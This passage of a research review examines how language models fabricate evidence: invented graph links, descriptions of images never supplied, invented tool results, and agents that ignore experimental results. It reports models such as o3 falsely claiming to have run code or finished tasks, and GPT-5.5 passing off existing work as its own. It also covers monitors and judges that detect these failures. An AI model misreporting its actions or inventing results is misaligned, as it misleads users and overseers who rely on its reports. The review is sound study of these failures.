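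The models that showed their reasoning also invented links in many responses that didn't wrongly call the graph impossible to colour. Sometimes the graph was impossible to colour anyway, and sometimes it could still be coloured with the extra link. In many responses, the model noticed the mistake and corrected it before answering. As with the invented chemical groups, counting only wrong answers would miss much of the fabrication.

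### Graphs in which one false link matters

The models were much more likely to invent links between the highest-numbered vertices than between others, even though missing links were about equally common everywhere. Heyman and Zylberberg had generated the graphs without favouring any vertex. In the Math wording, the most common false link was generally 6–7, and 5–6 and 5–7 were also common. In the Friends wording, it was between George and Heather, the seventh and eighth people on the list.

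The researchers used this pattern to predict which graphs the models would get wrong. They built two new sets of 400 colourable graphs, each containing 100 graphs with 20 links, 100 with 21, 100 with 22 and 100 with 23. The first set was otherwise random. In the second, which they call adversarial, every graph lacked the link 6–7 and would become impossible to colour if that link were added. The printed example doesn't qualify for the second set because it contains 6–7. It would qualify if the numbers 5 and 6 were swapped, because the critical missing link would then be 6–7 instead of 5–7.

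If models acted on the links they invented, they should make more errors on the adversarial graphs. For almost every model and wording, the error rate was lowest on the colourable graphs in the original set, higher on the random graphs with many links, and highest on the adversarial graphs. The exceptions were mostly models that made few errors on any set. In almost all the additional errors, the model wrongly answered "impossible".

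This is stronger evidence than an invented link in a trace, which the model may have written only to justify an answer it reached for some other reason. In that case, it would make no difference whether 6–7 was the link that mattered, and the adversarial graphs shouldn't cause extra errors. The test also needs only the final answers, so it doesn't depend on the programs that searched the text, and it works for o1-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI kept hidden.

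The models' reasoning text also agreed with their answers. In the original set, invented links explained only a small share of the wrong "impossible" answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from Grok 3 Mini at low effort. The share rose greatly on the random graphs with many links and again on the adversarial ones. These models made many errors for other reasons, but invented links became the main cause on graphs where they were more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

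The comparison is imperfect because the two new sets contain different graphs. Requiring 6–7 to be critical favours graphs with several critical missing links, so other invented links would also do more harm in the adversarial set. Those graphs may also be harder to colour in general. A cleaner test would use each graph twice, once with the critical missing link at 6–7 and once with the vertices renumbered to put it at 0–1. The two versions would be equally hard for any method that ignores the numbering, so a difference in errors could come only from how the model handles the numbers.

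Another experiment makes general difficulty a less likely explanation. In their earlier study, Heyman and Zylberberg measured a graph's difficulty by how often a simple program failed to colour it when working through the vertices one at a time without going back. The models made more errors on harder graphs, and the researchers concluded that the models were bad at exploring alternatives. But harder graphs also tended to have more links. When the researchers later compared graphs with the same number of links, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 tended to make fewer errors on the harder ones. The researchers couldn't explain this reversal, but it undermined their original conclusion.

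Heyman and Zylberberg also tested o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at high effort on larger puzzles, with twelve vertices and six colours. Both models had made almost no errors with eight vertices. With twelve, they got up to a few per cent wrong, again mostly by calling colourable graphs impossible. The link they invented most often was now 10–11, or Kathy and Larry in the Friends wording, so the errors were tied to whichever vertices came last rather than to the numbers 6 and 7. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models represent high-numbered items less distinctly, and that the models may confuse the prompt with their own earlier text.

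### GPT-4's invented links as a critic

Models invented links before they had long reasoning traces. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to confirm proposed graph colourings or point out what was wrong with them. GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings.

GPT-4 often objected that two linked vertices had the same colour. Across 500 proposed colourings, Stechly and colleagues counted 256 in which it invented a link and 107 in which it misstated a colour. It typically picked two vertices that did have the same colour and falsely claimed they were linked.

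Invented links were most common in critiques of colourings that the researchers had built to be correct. They appeared for 72 of these 100 colourings, but for only 26 of the 100 random ones. Random colourings break the rules in many places, so a critic that guesses will often name a real violation. The prompt may also have encouraged objections by asking for the errors, although it let GPT-4 report that there were none.

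These false objections made GPT-4's answers worse. It coloured 16% of 100 graphs correctly on its first attempt. When the researchers had it criticise and revise its own answers for up to 15 rounds, only 2% of the final answers were correct, because it kept rejecting good colourings and replacing them with worse ones. When a short program did the checking instead, 38% were correct. The program compares the two colours at each link in the graph's list, so it can't report a conflict on a link that isn't there.

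Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced the false rejections from 113 of the 118 to 71. But self-criticism with this change produced no correct final answers.

### Invented and forgotten links on a path

In graph colouring, an invented link can make a possible task look impossible. When the task is to find a route, an invented link can make it look as if there is a route when there isn't. If the model leaves out a real link, it can wrongly report that there is no route.

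In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. A path always existed, but on some sets of puzzles, more than half of the answers from models without special training in reasoning used links that weren't in the list. Reasoning models did this much less often.

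The rate generally fell as the puzzles became harder because the models more often answered that there was no path or gave an incomplete one, which left fewer chances to invent a link.

The researchers also read 40 of DeepSeek-R1's traces by hand, half ending in "no path" and half in a wrong path. A trace could contain more than one kind of mistake.

| Mistake in the trace | Answered "no path" (20 traces) | Gave a wrong path (20 traces) |
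|---|---|---|
| Left out a needed link partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Missed one of the links from the starting point | 5 | 3 |
| Invented a link | 2 | 16 |

The apparent frequency of invented links depends heavily on which wrong answers a reader examines. A path that follows only real links and reaches the destination is correct by definition, so a wrong path must include a false link or end in the wrong place. In 11 of the 20 wrong paths, DeepSeek-R1 both left out a real link and invented another. It typically missed the correct branch, followed the wrong one, and then could reach the destination only by inventing a link.

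If a model forgets a link and states that it is absent, that statement can also count as fabricated evidence. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 considered a link from 860 to 227 and wrote that it wasn't listed, although it was. Gemini-3-flash made the same kind of error when it claimed that a phage had no integrase gene, but DeepSeek-R1's error is far easier to disprove because the list of links is short and exact.

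### Tests of newer models

Later tests show that models still have trouble with listed graphs, but they provide less information about invented links. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, used real networks with up to 160 vertices. They used another model, o3-mini, to help sort the mistakes in wrong answers, and three postgraduate students checked some of its labels. One category covers misremembering the graph, and for Qwen3-32B it exceeded 21% on two of the three groups of tasks. This category includes both added and omitted links, so the share of invented links is unknown.

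Letting the models write and run code removed most of the errors. In one task, they had to count the vertices within a certain number of steps of a given vertex. On graphs with 121 to 160 vertices, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 100%, scored on its most common answer to each question. The graph was in the prompt as text, so the model presumably had to copy the links into its program. If so, it could copy them accurately, and its difficulty was keeping track of them while reasoning in prose.

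Two other benchmarks point to mistakes in carrying out a method rather than in choosing one. *GTBench* (2026) attributes 89% of GPT-5's failures on one group of graph-theory questions to errors in executing a correct method, such as miscounting links. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, including graph colouring. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly as the puzzles grew. The researchers checked the solutions with programs, which can show that a solution is invalid but not whether the model invented a link to reach it.

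The most recent results are from *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026), which tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and several of Google's Gemini 3 family. Its graphs consist of real scientific papers linked by citations, scattered through about 200,000 tokens of text. In many of the questions, most of that text is unrelated. One task is to determine whether a chain of citations connects two papers. This is much harder than looking through 21 links in a row, so the results can't be compared directly with those for graph colouring.

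Most of these models seem to miss links rather than invent them. When asked about chains of 16 or 32 papers, both GPT-5.6 models and all three Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every question, even when the chain existed. Weaker models also greatly underestimated how many papers they could reach from a given one.

Some models readily give up the search in a multiple-choice version of the task. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of the two GPT-5.6 models, picked the connected paper from a list of candidates 68% of the time. Tran and Saparov then added the option that none of the candidates was connected, which was never correct. Luna chose it in 85 of 100 questions, its accuracy fell to 14%, and it wrote roughly half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%.

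Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the only model that leaned towards "yes" when the chains were long. Tran and Saparov scored only the final answers, which can't show whether a wrong "yes" came from an invented link or a guess. There appears to be no published rate of invented links for any model released in 2026. A tester could measure one fairly simply by asking for the full chain, as Rameshkumar and colleagues did, and having a program check every link against the graph.

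## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

Language models that accept images sometimes describe images that nobody gave them. Researchers test for this by asking a question about an image, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without attaching one. A grounded reply would be that no image is attached. If the model gives a plate number, it has made the number up, and a checker can confirm this without a search program or a database. The missing image works as a control, like the shuffled DNA in the splice-site questions.

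Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named the problem in *Mirage*. A mirage is an answer that, with no sign of doubt, describes or relies on an image the model never received. Every visual detail in it is fabricated, whereas in the more familiar kind of hallucination a model adds a false detail to a real image.

### Two hundred questions with nothing attached

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in twenty categories, including X-rays, birds, handwriting and circuit diagrams. They asked GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several related models these questions without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

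The descriptions were often specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas license plate reading BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly ninety-eight people. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed structures that supposedly identified the tissue.

The wording of the prompt strongly affects how often models describe missing images. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described the missing images 90% to 100% of the time. Models detected the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, but this advantage largely disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

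These rates may be somewhat too high. GPT-5 read each reply and counted it as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) compared a similar judge, running on a smaller model, with human labels. The judge caught 96% of the mirages, but only 48% of the replies it called mirages were mirages. Those replies were to blank or wrong images, though, and a judge that reads only the text can easily mistake an honest description of a wrong image for a mirage. That mistake isn't possible when there is no image, so the error is probably smaller here.

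In medicine, the invented images tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from a skin photograph, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide, 200 times each. They told the model that there was one attachment, but attached nothing. "Normal" was among the most common single diagnoses, but diseases together outnumbered it, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive one of these diagnoses without being warned that the model had seen no image.

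### Right answers without the image

A model can also answer correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks of questions about images or video, once normally and once with the visual material removed. They then calculated

mirage score = 100% × (accuracy without images) / (accuracy with images)

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

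The mirage score does not correct for guessing. If a model scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with the images and guesses blindly without them, it gets 50% right by chance and its mirage score is 63%. The table compares percentage accuracy to the percentage expected from guessing on three of the benchmarks, using counts from the same paper.

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1, no images | GPT-5.1, with images | Gemini-3-Pro, no images | Gemini-3-Pro, with images |
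|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 32.1 | 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 37.9 | 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 44.6 | 81.0 |

Without the images, both models still did much better than guessing. GPT-5.1 kept 45% to 57% of its advantage over guessing, and Gemini-3-Pro kept 25% to 35%. On the first two benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro gained more from the images than it scored without them. This conflicts with the paper's claim that the score without images was larger than the gain in every case, so the images seem to matter more for some models than the headline figures suggest.

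The models must have been using clues in the text. Some diagnoses are common, some wrong options are implausible, and some questions may have been in the training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy, which suggests the model had learned something about how those benchmarks are written.

To test how well a model could answer using such clues, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On questions held back from training, it outperformed all the large models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

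One correct answer without the images could be luck, but a score far above chance means the benchmark is partly measuring something other than the ability to read images. A high score with the images is then weaker evidence of that ability. The result also discredits the traces. A trace might attribute a diagnosis to a shadow in the left lung when the model had received no image. The invented shadow may still have influenced the answer, as Chem-R's draft formulas did.

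Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions written with an image and those written without one. They support this with examples rather than a blind test of whether readers can tell the two apart. If this holds generally, readers can't establish from a reasoning trace that the model used the image, even when the image was supplied and the answer is right.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. This method may miss many such questions. Without images, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues take this to mean that the model works differently when it behaves as though it has an image. However, the guessing prompt also asked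 for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

A stricter proposed filter, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed about three-quarters of each of the three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

That drop exaggerates the problem. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter removes many questions that do need the image. It also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures.

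### When the image is there

It is much harder to detect a model that receives the image but doesn't use it. Its description may match the image perfectly and still be what it would have written anyway. One test is to ask the same question with and without the image and compare the replies. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, used this comparison to label replies that models wrote with the image present:

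| What the model wrote without the image | Label for its reply with the image |
|---|---|
| The same answer, in similar words | Mirage-like |
| That it couldn't answer, or was unsure, without the image | Not mirage-like |
| A confident reply with a different answer or different content | Ambiguous, and left out |

These labels are only a proxy for whether the model used the image. Suppose a model answers that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and gives the same answer in the same words when the X-ray is missing. It may have ignored the X-ray the first time, or it may have read it correctly and the X-ray showed what the question already suggested. The opposite label is also uncertain, because a model that declines to answer without an image may still ignore the image when it receives one.

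Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe this kind of mirage directly from the output. They tried two other labelling rules but rejected them because the probes predicted the resulting labels less accurately. The labels they kept are therefore easier to predict, but may not be more correct.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes to predict the label from the activations of two open models, with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They then trained the probes on pairs of replies about the same image, in which one wording had produced a mirage-like reply and another had not.

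The simplest probes of each layer's main output were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the replies scored 45% to 67%. The probes did better in every comparison, but in one case by only about one percentage point, so they provide modest evidence of a hidden signal.

Another type of probe reached 71% to 97% by using the difference between the activations with and without the image. Ahmed and colleagues, who ran the released code, report that each set of activations includes the answer the model gave in that condition. A reply counts as "not mirage-like" when the model expressed doubt or declined to answer without the image, so the probe may mostly be detecting that doubt or refusal.

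Replacing the image is a more demanding test than removing it, because the model still receives an image of the expected kind. Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on 500 questions, replacing each image with another from the same field. The model's answer changed, at least in wording, in 86.8% of cases, so it wasn't ignoring the image. But it switched from answering to declining in only 1.0% of cases, which shows that a model can respond to an image without detecting that it is the wrong one.

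A model may also use part of an image and fill in the rest from what is typical. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 tasks that use images biologists work with, such as gels, cell counts and phylogenetic trees. The best two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each got 26.5% right. One mistake the paper describes is substituting prior expectations for evidence in the image. For example, a model given a map of a plasmid's genes might report a gene's usual length instead of working it out from the positions shown. This error is hard to catch because the usual length is often close to the true one.

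Outright invention was uncommon in VIALS. Findings that the image didn't support made up at most 4.3% of any model's errors, while miscounting made up 28% to 42%. To produce these figures, a language model assigned each error one main cause. If a tested model gave a typical length instead of measuring the one in the image, that error could have been labelled "incorrect value", so invention may account for a larger share.

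### Screening the image or training the model to decline

Software can detect a missing image by checking whether a file is attached. Blank images and wrong files are harder to detect. Researchers have tried screening images before the model answers and training the model to decline.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built a detector on CLIP, a published model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Their detector compares the question with small patches of the image at each of CLIP's 32 layers. They expected the match to grow stronger in the later layers if the image is relevant. The score is

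0.50 × final match + 0.25 × late match + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

where the final match compares the question with the whole image, and the late match averages the ten best patches in each of the later layers. The gain is how much the late match exceeds the early one, and the slope is the trend across all layers. If the score is too low, the system withholds the answer. A simpler check on brightness and contrast catches blank images.

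In one example, a model had to state how a patient was positioned for a scan. It answered that the patient was lying on their back, whether it received the right scan, an unrelated image or a blank one. The detector's score was 0.210 for the right scan and 0.075 for the unrelated image.

Miah and colleagues tested 14 models on 19,004 pairs of questions and images. The pairs were split equally between the right image, another image from the same field, an image from a different field, and a black image. They define the mirage rate as the share of all pairs in which the system answers without the right image, so it can't exceed 75%. Without a detector, the rate ranged from 57.3%, for Claude Opus 4.8, to 75.0%. Adding a detector lowered it to 7.5% for every model. The rate was the same across models because the detector uses only the image and the question.

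The prompt probably inflated the starting rates by leaving models little room to object to the missing image. It asked for a direct answer with no explanation, and only a letter for multiple-choice questions. When Ahmed and colleagues added a nearly identical instruction to their own test, one model's rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9%.

Asking the model to classify the image before answering also cut the rate from 57.3% to 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 72.6% to 17.7% for GPT-5.4, but it made no difference for the weakest model.

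The detector's main drawback is that it rejects many valid images. It put 16.5% of the pairs in the wrong category, including 7.5 percentage points that were invalid images it accepted. Nearly all of the other 9 points must be valid images it rejected. Since a quarter of the pairs had a valid image, it rejected about a third of the valid images. A more elaborate version, which also uses the model's own assessment of the image, reached mirage rates of 5.9% to 7.2% but still rejected 19% to 37% of the valid images.

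The detector also works poorly on images that look alike. On ReXVQA, its score distinguished the right chest X-ray from another patient's no better than chance, and this is the mix-up a hospital would most need to catch.

Ahmed and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, changed the model instead. They argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to look at an image when the question already suggests the answer. In terms of the loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce, the best model that ignores images is worse than the best model that uses them by exactly

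I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, V the image, Q the question and H a measure of uncertainty. If the answer to a certain question is "no" 90% of the time and the image always settles it, the difference is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" are equally common. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline them.

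Their method therefore shows the model each training question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from a different field. The correct response in the last three cases is to decline to answer. In an earlier stage, the component that passes image information to the language model learns to distinguish right images from wrong ones. Across 15 training runs on ten open models, the mirage rate fell from a range of 45.0–88.2% to a range of 2.9–18.1%.

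The wrong images were essential. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right image raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image still left the rate at 77.3%.

This method also makes models decline valid images, at rates that vary widely between runs. Four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random starting point produced models that declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, came from a run on InternVL3-8B that declined 44.3% of valid images. Another run on the same model declined only 6.2% but had a mirage rate of 13.5%. Wrong images from the same field remained the hardest. On average, the trained Qwen models produced mirages for 24.4% of these, compared with 0.4% of black images.

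The two sets of rates can't be used to rank the methods:

| | Detector | Training to decline |
|---|---|---|
| What the rate is a share of | All pairs, a quarter of them valid | Invalid pairs only |
| Mirage rate before | 57.3–75.0% | 45.0–88.2% |
| Mirage rate after | 7.5% | 2.9–18.1% |
| Valid images declined | About a third | 2.6–44.3% |

The detector's 7.5% becomes 10% as a share of invalid pairs, but that still isn't comparable with Ahmed and colleagues' figure. Miah and colleagues counted every invalid pair that the detector let through. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the replies using a caption of the image, so a model that accurately described a wrong image wasn't counted as producing a mirage. The models and prompts also differed.

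Ahmed and colleagues instead tested a simpler detector, which uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to measure how well the image matches the question. They set it to decline about as many valid images as each trained model did. The trained model had the lower mirage rate in 9 of 13 comparisons and the detector in 1, with no clear difference in the other 3. On chest X-rays, however, the detector did better than the trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A detector also works with models whose weights are private, which outsiders can't retrain this way.

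## Tool results and experiments that never happened

Language models also invent the results of tests and searches that never took place. Many of these cases involve agents, which are language models connected to software that can act on their behalf. To open a database or run a program, the model must write a request that names a tool and gives the details, such as get_balance for account 4471. The surrounding software, which engineers call a harness, reads the request, runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input. The model learns what the tool returned only from this added text. If the harness saves every request and output, the log is the ground truth for any claim about what the tool returned.

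Here is a short invented log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Model requests get_balance for account 4471 |
| 10:02:41 | Error: no response after 30 seconds |
| 10:02:44 | Model replies to the user: "I checked the account. The balance is £1,286.40." |

A checker finds one call to the tool in the log and no output, so the model never got the £1,286.40 reading it reported. The figure might still be the right balance by luck.

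A reply can be correct even if its figures don't appear in the log, for example if the tool returned 128640 pence and the reply says £1,286.40. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tried a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool outputs. Without the monitor, an agent using GPT-4o-mini got 56% of all tasks wrong, but it got only 24% wrong among the tasks whose answers the monitor withheld for this reason. List numbering and parts of dates caused some of the false alarms.

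### Code that o3 could not have run

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running any. Such a claim can be refuted without a log, because a model can't use a tool it doesn't have. That August, in the system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks it hadn't, or fabricated prior experiences.

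The card also compares o3 with GPT-5's reasoning version. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool disabled or returning errors | 61% | 11% |
| Coding task with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |
| Question about a chart, with the chart missing | 87% | 9% |
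| Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The first three tests closely resemble that training, which may be why the improvement is larger there than in ordinary conversations. The last row is less certain than it looks because it comes from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and OpenAI estimated the monitor's accuracy on a separate internal dataset. That row also covers many kinds of deception besides invented tool results.

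Newer models still make some false claims about their work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats the checks on representative conversations and adds one for a behaviour found earlier in GPT-5.1, using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. In such a case, a log would contain a real tool call. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 had higher rates than GPT-5.4 in some categories of deception and lower rates in others. In OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-5.5 also acted more often as though existing work was its own, which an edit history can disprove.

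### Failures with and without an error message

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests what models report when a tool runs but returns no usable output. It uses 1,024 requests for exact values held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance or the stock of a product. The harness forced the model to call the tool, which always failed. The model could retry, but the output was the same each time.

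Two of the eight kinds of failure came with an error status, while the other six had the status "ok" but a missing or unusable value. Sethi and colleagues' main results cover the 688 requests for a value that the tool was supposed to provide. The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was instructed to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
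| A server error or a timeout, with an error status | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Overall, 14.1% of the replies (97 of 688) were dishonest. Nearly all of these gave a value without warning. Sethi and colleagues also counted a reply as dishonest if it withheld the value but gave a made-up policy or limitation as the reason.

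These rates probably overstate how often the model invented a value. A reply that "the balance is #Zx!!" counts as fabrication even if the tool returned exactly those characters. Such a reply is useless and misleading, but it matches the log. Sethi and colleagues don't separate these replies from those with a made-up number. More than half of the 97 cases involved redacted or unreadable values, which the model could easily repeat by mistake.

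Gemini 2.5 Flash always honestly reported timeouts like the one in the invented log. But error messages don't prevent deception in every model. OpenAI's browsing test included tools that returned error codes, and o3's responses were deceptive 61% of the time.

When the instructions left out the sentence about relying on the tool's value, the dishonest share fell from 14.1% to 10.2%. Adding that sentence also increased fabrication by 6 to 17 percentage points in the three other models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. With the standard prompts from three popular agent frameworks, Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest 12% to 25% of the time. Sethi and colleagues examined nine such frameworks and found no instructions in any of them for what the model should do when a tool fails.

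The most effective remedy was making the model write a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", before its answer. This cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to verify the output, without giving it a way to report failure, only reduced them to 6.5%. Part of the problem seems to be that the instructions require an answer, as in *GenomeQA*, where the prompt gave models no permitted way to report finding no evidence.

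However, every tool call in this benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. Sethi and colleagues don't report how often the status line makes a model reject a good result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family, produced the labels, and one person checked only 30 of them.

### Answers with no tool call behind them

A model can also report a result without running a tool at all. Gurram looked for this in 13 models that answered requests about calendars, weather, medical records and shopping, using simulated tools. The rule marks a trace as fabricated if two conditions hold:

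- The agent obtained no tool output.
- The final answer states a result or an action that could only have come from a tool.

Refusals, empty answers, bare placeholders and statements of what the agent intends to do don't count.

Gurram compared the rule with two LLM judges, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o, on all 734 traces without a tool call from one set of runs. The published rates imply that the rule flagged 331 of these traces. GPT-4.1-mini also flagged 319 of them, which gives the rule a precision of 96.4%. It flagged about 162 others that the rule missed, so the rule found 66.3% of the cases the judge did. If the judge, like the rule, doesn't count bare placeholders as fabrication, that share rises to 73.0%.

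No human had labelled these traces for fabrication, so the true recall and fabrication rates are unknown, and Gurram treats the comparisons as provisional. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, the fabrication rate across all runs is 38.5% by the rule and 65.5% by the judge. The two judges agreed closely, but both are OpenAI models and could make the same mistakes.

Under the rule, the rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The harness caused much of this. In 462 of the 469 proprietary-model traces without a tool call, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer in a single response. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the request, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's output.

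The invented results are still false, but a better harness would probably lower their rates. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Making the model stop writing after each tool request would prevent many of the invented results.

Readers who see only an agent's answers can easily miss fabricated tool results. Gurram had three people judge 100 answers against short descriptions of the tasks. In eight cases, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result, and most of the judges accepted it. Simple text matching did even worse. It marked 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers as correct on 306 tasks, although only 5.6% passed a check of the tool calls and the values they should have returned.

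To test whether simulated tools affected the results, Gurram ran a pilot in which four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference within the 10-point margin Gurram had set in advance for treating the two as equivalent. GPT-4.1 was the exception. Its rate was about 9 points lower with real tools, and its margin of error was too wide to establish equivalence.

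The pilot used different tasks and a looser definition, under which any confident answer without a successful tool call counted as fabricated. Some tasks were general questions, so a model could count as fabricating even if it answered correctly from memory and didn't claim to have searched.

### Untested claims, ignored results and invented results

Agents that run experiments can misuse evidence without inventing any. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) had agents work on laboratory problems in eight areas, such as identifying the metals in a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. Most of the experiments were simulated, but one set of tasks used a real atomic force microscope. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

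Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports 619 annotated tasks. The agent ignored evidence at least once in 68% of them, and in 53% it made what Science News describes as claims without supporting evidence. The paper defines this second category more narrowly, as a hypothesis for which the agent designed no test.

Neither figure counts invented results. Suppose an agent has to identify the metal in a solution and can request a flame test:

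| What the agent does | What the log shows | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| States that the metal is sodium and moves on | No test | Untested claim |
| Runs a flame test, then still assumes the metal is sodium | Green flame, which points to copper | Ignored result |
| Reports a yellow flame, which points to sodium | No flame test | Invented result |

Only the last row necessarily involves fabricated evidence. The untested claim could be true, and in the second row the evidence is real but the agent doesn't use it. A program can detect the invented result by checking that the log contains no flame test. Detecting an ignored result is much harder because it requires judging whether the agent should have changed its conclusion.

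Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make these judgments, although it was also one of the models being tested. On a sample of 25 traces, its labels matched human labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other.

The 68% is also consistent with agents using most of their evidence. An agent that gets 20 results per run and has a 5% chance of ignoring each one will ignore at least one result in 64% of its runs. The rate was highest, at 82%, on tasks that mainly required carrying out a known procedure, and was 60% on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. Some of the results ignored in the procedural tasks may have been routine outputs that needed no response.

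More worryingly, an agent revised a belief because evidence had contradicted it in only 26% of traces. Even this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other traces contained contradictory evidence. The three models are also no longer current.

### What a log cannot settle

A log records what a tool returned, but not how the model interpreted it. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, studied this by giving eight models arithmetic problems and a faulty calculator. Each calculation had a 15% chance of coming back wrong, usually by a small amount. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they knew both the returned result and the correct one.

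In one case, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and reached the right answer. The log doesn't show whether the model noticed the error, misread the output or had already worked out the product itself. If the model had written that the calculator returned 6, it would have misreported the tool result, even though 6 is the correct product.

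Between 10% and 85% of the errors whose effect the researchers could trace were silently corrected like this, depending on the model. These shares are approximate because the detection program relied on set phrases to identify when a model had noticed an error.

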